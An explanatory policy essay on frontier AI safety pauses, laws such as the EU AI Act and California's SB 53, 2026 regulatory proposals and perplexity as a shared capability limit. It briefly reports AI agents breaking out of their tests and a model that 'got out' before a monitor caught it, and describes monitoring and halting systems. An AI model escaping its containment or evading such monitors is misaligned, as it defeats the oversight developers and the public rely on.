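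The evidence on what a pause achieves is mixed. OpenAI spent its August pause isolating its research systems and extending its monitoring, but a model still got out in September. OpenAI says a monitor, a second model that watches the one in training, caught it. Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from capability work to alignment, security and monitoring, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and says it has dealt with over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. A few weeks are clearly enough for this kind of work, but nobody knows how long it would take to align a system much more capable than its developers.

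Anthropic's argument that a company needs the lead to do good safety research is harder to check. A developer three months behind still has models as capable as the best ones from three months earlier, and can study most problems on them. But some dangers may appear only in the newest models, and a company that loses customers can afford fewer researchers.

Falling behind during pauses this short also hasn't been very expensive so far. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so the rise isn't a clean test, but investors didn't panic. Anthropic did warn in its filing that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

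An earlier sacrifice was probably larger. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later wrote that this likely gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is one company's estimate of its own loss, but it suggests that a four-month delay is almost long enough for a leader to lose its lead.

None of the five pauses led another company to announce a matching one. Anthropic's August halts came after its own test failures. OpenAI responded to the November delay by proposing common limits on capabilities. The main developers signed a joint letter about pacing in the summer, but Axios noted at the time that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Developers seem to match each other more readily on measures that cause little delay, such as embedded outside evaluators.

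Anthropic said in June that a general pause would hold only if all the leading laboratories took part and had a credible way to show they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. Five months later Anthropic delayed its training unilaterally, which is some evidence against his view but doesn't show that other laboratories would have joined.

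### When a lone pause is worth its cost

The case for pausing is clearest when the danger comes from the developer's own systems, such as agents that keep breaking out of their tests. The company is then adding to the total risk, so pausing makes sense even on Kaplan's reasoning. OpenAI's halts in August and September and Anthropic's in August were all of this kind.

A pause can often be narrow. After the July break-in, OpenAI began by stopping only the runs that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. It has since built a system called Control Room, which gives each research job its own identity and can halt any one of them within 35 seconds. The more precisely a company can stop the dangerous work, the less it gives up by pausing and the weaker its excuse for continuing.

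A developer in the lead has a further reason to pause, because it can give defenders more time, as Anthropic did with Mythos. A developer in third place can't do that, but it also can't claim that reckless companies will set the pace if it stops, since others already set the pace. The losses from pausing would fall mostly on the developer itself.

The longer a pause lasts, the more likely a rival is to overtake. A six-week pause is fairly safe for a developer with a three-month lead. An open-ended halt to solve alignment isn't, and a company that needs one probably can't get what it needs by stopping while rivals continue. Frequent short pauses also add up. A developer that has to stop for six weeks twice a year loses almost a quarter of its time, and if pauses become frequent enough, it would do better to train more slowly throughout.

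A company has the least reason to pause alone when it trails the leaders and its model's only dangerous ability, such as help with known weapons, is already available from an equally good free model. Attackers could use the free model instead. The company should keep the safeguards that still catch some people and put the rest of its effort elsewhere.

A pause would be more convincing if the developer said beforehand what it would do with the time and which results would end the pause, because outsiders could then tell it from a delay in the schedule. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who could confirm the planned and actual starting dates, although thezvi says companies have so far given such evaluators less access than they promised. Now that Anthropic sells shares to the public, it could also put the dates in its filings to investors, where a false date would be expensive.

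## Making the obligations the same for every developer

A developer that pauses alone risks falling behind because its rivals don't have to stop. If every developer had to add the same safeguard at the same capability threshold, a rival reaching that threshold would not give the others a reason to do less.

In the earlier invented example, the weapons filter prevents only 0.72 successful attacks per 1,000 attempts when 80% of the people it blocks switch to an equally capable rival with no filter. If the rival has to run an equally good filter, that filter blocks nine in ten of the people who switch, and the developer's filter prevents about 3.3 attacks per 1,000 attempts. The rival's filter also prevents more attacks than it would if the developer had no filter.

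A common rule also means developers lose less business by being careful, since users who dislike a refusal can't get a looser service from a competitor. OpenAI makes this argument in its November statement, where it calls shared standards essential to keep cautious companies from falling behind.

Uniform obligations aren't enough, though. Suppose a law required safeguards from every developer whose model added significant risk beyond that of models already on the market. The first release without safeguards would raise that baseline and weaken the duty for every company. A uniform rule also needs a baseline that rivals' releases can't change, and it has to set the threshold and the safeguards itself instead of leaving them to each company.

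### What existing laws fix

The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach, because it covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. A model falls into this category if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators presume this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

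The baseline in this definition rises as the leading models improve. Suppose a model can guide a novice through making a weapon, and a year later the leading models are much stronger. The older model is as dangerous as before, but it no longer matches the most advanced ones, so its provider could try to rebut the presumption. The computing figure makes rebuttal harder, since it stays the same until the European Commission changes it.

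Most large developers show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Under the code, each company sets its own thresholds by defining risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and refer to what the model can do, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them.

The code does let a company skip some steps, such as an evaluation by outside testers, if its new model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have passed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code appeared. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think that model's risk is unacceptable. A competitor clause, by contrast, would let a developer compare its model with a dangerous one and show only that it is no worse.

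Signing the code is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that doesn't sign still has to meet the Act's requirements and must find another way to prove it.

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

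The definition excludes information that people can get in substantially similar form from a public source "other than a foundation model". This amounts to a baseline without AI. A developer doesn't have to count the risk of its model repeating a textbook's explanation of how to grow a pathogen, but it does if the only other source of that explanation is a free AI model. The wording is better than Amazon's "publicly available research or tools", which could include the free model.

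The exclusion still has gaps. Somebody could post a model's answers on a website, and a developer might then argue that the website is the source. It also covers only information, so it wouldn't help a developer whose model carried out an attack or coached a novice through a failed experiment.

SB 53 defines what counts as a catastrophe but lets each company set its own capability thresholds. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that explains which thresholds they use, how they test for them and what they do when a model reaches one.

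OpenAI's legal framework shows what companies can do with that freedom. It keeps the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical weapons but sets no baseline date for cyberattacks. A model is in the lowest cyberattack tier if its help is "equivalent to publicly available resources", and in the next one if it removes "existing bottlenecks" for small organisations. GLM-5.3 is now publicly available and may already have removed some of those bottlenecks. The wording would therefore allow OpenAI to put a new model in a lower tier because GLM-5.3 already offers similar help, though OpenAI isn't known to interpret its tiers this way.

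New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that legislators passed in 2025 would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, a uniform but vague duty. The final version dropped the ban and follows California's approach. Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counts all three states' laws as laws about safety frameworks, and Amodei describes them as transparency legislation, so the Illinois law probably leaves the main choices to companies too.

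### Keeping one's own promises

Two companies could fully obey California's law and protect the public to very different degrees. Suppose company A promises filters, identity checks and monitoring for any model that can help novices make weapons, and company B promises only that its model will refuse such requests. Each company must do what it wrote, so A would break the law by quietly dropping its monitoring, while B could legally operate without any.

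A can also rewrite its promise. It must publish any material change within 30 days and give a reason, but the law sets no standard for that reason. A company could cite a competitor's model that lacks safeguards, or it could put a competitor clause in its framework from the start and comply with the law by following the framework.

Laws of this kind may even discourage specific promises. A court could check whether a company had kept a promise to stop 95% of attackers, but it could hardly do so for a promise of "appropriate safeguards", so a careful lawyer would recommend the vaguer wording.

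Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the legal document. thezvi objects to Anthropic writing a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He describes this as one submission for the law and a different one "for real". OpenAI likewise keeps its competitor clause out of its legal document.

The duties that already apply equally to every large developer mostly concern information. California requires these developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, and New York will allow 72 hours. Neither state lets a company lie about following its own framework. Developers also know too little about one another to verify a claim that a rival is careless, and these rules help with that.

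### The proposals of 2026

Several proposals went further than the laws. In June OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation, and eight days later Anthropic published its own. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compares the two. Under OpenAI's plan, an outside evaluator would assess models but couldn't block a release. Anthropic wants a system like aviation's, in which the government can block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests. The institute also points out that policymakers would have to create most of what OpenAI's plan depends on, including the definitions of the thresholds.

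Amodei said in June that President Trump's executive order on AI should go further and require tests for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic also wanted fines based on a company's worldwide revenue that increase with repeated violations.

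In July, 1,134 staff of leading developers, including OpenAI, signed a letter asking for government support for an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). They did not propose a limit themselves.

Amodei's September essay called for embedded evaluators at each company, joint work by democratic governments and industry on the pace of AI, and coordination with China. Later that month, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and that companies will police themselves. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to the embedded evaluators he proposed.

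His essay of 30 November sets out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* summarises them as risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests, with government power to block a model, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model may help build its successors, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before advancing further.

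The waiting period before a new model can be used in research shows how much more a company will accept if its rivals must accept it too. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic's own wait is 14 days and could grow over time, but Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for all developers. If a company finished a new model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of research for 8% of the cycle, and a 60- to 90-day wait would keep it out for a third to a half.

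| Proposal | Same for every developer | Who could stop a model | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, June | Assessment by an outside evaluator | Nobody | Definitions of the thresholds; who assesses |
| Anthropic, June | Tests for four dangers | The government | What counts as failing |
| White House accord, September | Controls, auditor, board committee | The company itself | Any capability threshold |
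| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | A ban on AI that surpasses human intellect, and a temporary pause | The government | How to tell when a model surpasses people |
| Amodei, November | Five principles, including a 60- to 90-day wait | The government | Where the safety thresholds lie |
| OpenAI, November | Limits on how capable models may become | Not specified | The first limit; who checks; the penalty |

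Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in the fourth row. It would deal with rivals most simply, because no American developer could lawfully cross its line. But it does little to guide decisions about models that could help with weapons, because that issue already arises with existing models far below superintelligence. Its pause would also last only until Congress passed comprehensive rules.

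None of the proposals yet includes a numerical threshold at which a company must act. The Institute for Progress (IFP) describes how such thresholds might be set for automated AI research. Analysts would specify which research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each, and a developer that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources elsewhere. This is weaker than a prohibition, because a company could forgo the incentive if it expected to gain enough from continuing.

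People who want stricter rules distrust the source of these plans. In a social media post, Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised Amodei's essay but said Anthropic should be judged on its actions. According to Common Dreams, he objected that the only bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an October industry draft that would override some state laws and mostly stop the government from blocking models. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI thinks AI progress could still speed up dramatically under Amodei's waiting periods.

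### Perplexity as a common measure

OpenAI has proposed a way to measure where a shared limit would apply. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text. During training, a model reads a text piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece, called a token. The log-perplexity, or loss, is the average of how surprised the model was by the tokens that really came next:

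L = −(1/T) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T)

Here T is the number of tokens and p is the probability the model gave to each correct one. A model that always predicted the right token with certainty would score 0. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, e^(−L) gives the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw |
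|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Answers to open problems in mathematics |
| Not yet reached at publication | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown, but OpenAI expects new capabilities |

The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* reports that Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and specifies what developers must achieve before going past it, with further limits to follow. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He thinks AI-led research could bring a surge of advances as soon as 2027, and that work on monitoring is likely to progress more slowly.

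A shared score has advantages over the thresholds now in law. Those thresholds are based on the number of computing operations, so they miss improvements from more efficient training, which perplexity reflects. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi) quotes a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, who makes this point but doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure. Developers also have the score during training, before they have to decide about a release.

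However, the score is easy to distort because it depends on how many tokens a model's software cuts the text into. Suppose two equally good models each have a total surprise of 200 on the same file, but one model's software cuts the file into 250 tokens and the other's cuts it into 200. Their scores are 0.80 and 1.00, so on OpenAI's scale the first looks close to dangerous hacking ability and the second looks like the original ChatGPT. Dividing total surprise by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this.

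Choosing the test text is a harder problem. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* reports that OpenAI takes its figures from its own internal code, which other companies' models have never seen and might predict worse without being less capable. A neutral body could keep a common test text secret. But under a cap, a company benefits from a bad score, which it could get by leaving out training data similar to the test text, and it would be hard to prove that it did so on purpose.

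Perplexity also leaves out much of what makes a model dangerous, because it describes the first stage of training and companies later improve their models in ways that hardly change it. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little on OpenAI's scale, although GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and is far more capable. GLM-5.3 is a clearer case because Z.AI built it from the same base model as GLM-5.2. A cap on the base model's perplexity would have applied equally to both, even though GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high at writing attacks.

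Pachocki lists several of these weaknesses himself, and OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other evaluations. Nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, so a limit also can't be set just below a known danger. It would need a wide margin, which every company would want to narrow.

Perplexity could work as a trigger for a company to stop and test its model, but a poor score shouldn't excuse a company from testing. To cover help with weapons, a common rule would still need biology tests and a fixed baseline. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* noted that no comparable figures from other laboratories were available, and questioned whether Anthropic and the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.

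### Rivals abroad and weights already public

A country can regulate foreign companies only when they do business in its market. The EU can fine a Chinese company that offers its model in Europe, but it can't control what the company publishes at home for anyone to download. An American rule would have the same problem, and American developers could then argue that thresholds should move because Chinese models already exceed them, instead of pointing to one another's models.

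That argument has limits, because the lead that Amodei thinks American companies have over Chinese ones leaves room for a few weeks of testing. By thezvi's account, Amodei also answers the objection by supporting three bills on access to chips, which would slow Chinese developers. In *AI*, a newsletter post about who will write next year's rules, Parekh (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has taken the opposite side from Amodei on China and open models all year.

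An agreement with China would address the objection more directly. After Trump's summit with President Xi in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and said it wanted more cooperation. The hotline doesn't commit either country to any safeguard, but it may help them agree on what counts as an incident, which they would need for a common threshold. AI Futures Project had proposed reaching an international agreement before regulating domestically, but now thinks it may be good to start with domestic rules.

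No rule can recall weights that people have already downloaded. If an equally good open-weight model is available, the filter in the weapons example again prevents only 0.72 successes, no matter how many hosted competitors must also run filters. A common rule can still keep developers from releasing the weights of the next, stronger model, and legislators can put duties on companies that host open models and on companies that sell DNA. These measures help only once they take effect, so a one-year delay allows another year of releases that nobody can undo.

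A uniform rule should not require every hosted model to refuse questions that a free model answers equally well, because that would burden everyone and prevent little harm. Legislators could let a safeguard lapse in such a case, but a public body should make that decision for all developers at once, based on published evidence, and leave the threshold and its baseline unchanged.

### Competition law and low minimums

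Companies that wrote the rule themselves might break competition law. The United States and the EU restrict agreements between competitors to hold back products or limit output, and an agreement not to train stronger models could look like one. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would endanger the public, but the court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad.

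Common technical standards usually carry less legal risk than agreed limits on output, and government rules carry even less. This may explain why developers keep asking governments to set shared limits. Publishing perplexity scores, as OpenAI did, is also easier to defend than exchanging them in private.

Competition authorities have good reason for their suspicion. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because, together with Daimler, they had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could similarly agree not to exceed a safety standard and defend the agreement as cooperation.

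A low legal minimum can help or harm, depending on what the leading companies do and how attackers behave. Suppose five hosted services have equally dangerous models, and their filters block 90%, 85%, 60%, 30% and 0% of the would-be attackers who use them. The two services with the strongest filters each serve 40% of would-be attackers, and the other three split the remaining 20% equally. A law then requires every service to block at least 60%.

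| Situation | Blocked, if people try one service | Blocked, if they try all five |
|---|---|---|
| No law | 76% | 0% |
| Minimum of 60%, and the best two keep their filters | 82% | 17% |
| Minimum of 60%, and the best two drop to it | 60% | 8% |

(Invented figures. They assume that each filter works independently of the others.)

Even a low minimum helps against persistent attackers, because it removes services that have no filter. But if the companies with the best safeguards relax them, it makes misuse easier for people who try only the product they know. Legislators could prevent this by setting the minimum near the level the best companies have already reached, or by also holding each company to its own published promises, as California does.

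Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm even when they comply. Liability matters if the legal minimum is low, because a company that drops to it would still have to explain to a court why it abandoned a better safeguard. According to Quartz, Anthropic's June plan would keep state rules unless Congress passed something at least as strict. The October draft that Bullock described would have done nearly the opposite.

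### Enforcement

A uniform duty removes the excuse only if companies expect their rivals to comply. Suppose a company gains $300 million by skipping the required tests and releasing a model six weeks early, and regulators catch half of these violations. The fine has to exceed $600 million to make the violation unprofitable. California can fine a company at most $1 million per violation. The EU can fine a company 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is more, so its fines can reach $600 million only for companies with at least $20 billion in revenue.

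Blocking a release works better than a fine, because a company can't treat it as a cost of doing business. The United States already blocks releases, but without giving companies a common rule. ARI wrote in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models, based on criteria it hadn't specified. A developer can't tell in advance whether its model will pass, or whether its competitor faced the same test, so each can still suspect that the others got an easier one.

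The harder problem is judging the models. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, quoted in Common Dreams, argue that case-by-case regulation will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become. They fear that companies would carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Their criticism applies most strongly to sabotage and loss of control. For hacking, AISI and CAISI can already compare models well enough to find large differences, so a regulator could begin there. For biology the evidence is thinner, and a rule would have to treat a model as past the threshold unless tests can rule that out.

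A regulator needs staff who can read the tests and who don't depend on the companies for their next job. Embedded evaluators could provide some of the information, if companies give them the access they promised. Legislation may come sooner than in the past because, as Parekh notes, Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. But President Trump, who has vowed never to "stifle" AI, would still have to sign any bill, or Congress would have to override his veto.

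### Smaller developers

The same obligation costs a small company a larger share of its revenue. A testing programme that costs $5 million a year takes 1% of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 0.01% at one that earns $50 billion. Large developers know this, which is one reason to look carefully at the rules they propose. Lawfare reports that Amodei has repeatedly said regulation should spare smaller companies that don't work at the frontier.

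Laws usually exempt small developers. California applies its full duties only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The exemption spares many people pointless work, because thousands of small models will never come near a dangerous capability.

A model's usefulness to attackers doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. A company with $400 million in revenue could publish an open-weight model that helps novices make weapons and owe California no safety framework. A developer could also reach the same ability with far less computing by training its model on a stronger model's answers. Every larger competitor could then cite the exempt model as a reason to loosen its own thresholds.

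It would be better to assign the duties according to what a model can do. A cheap screening test could clear most small models within a day or so, and only those that failed it would need the full assessment. Public institutes could run that assessment free for companies below a certain revenue, which would cost the taxpayer little because few small developers would need it. The safeguards should be the same for every developer past the threshold, since a small company's unguarded model is as useful to an attacker as a large company's.
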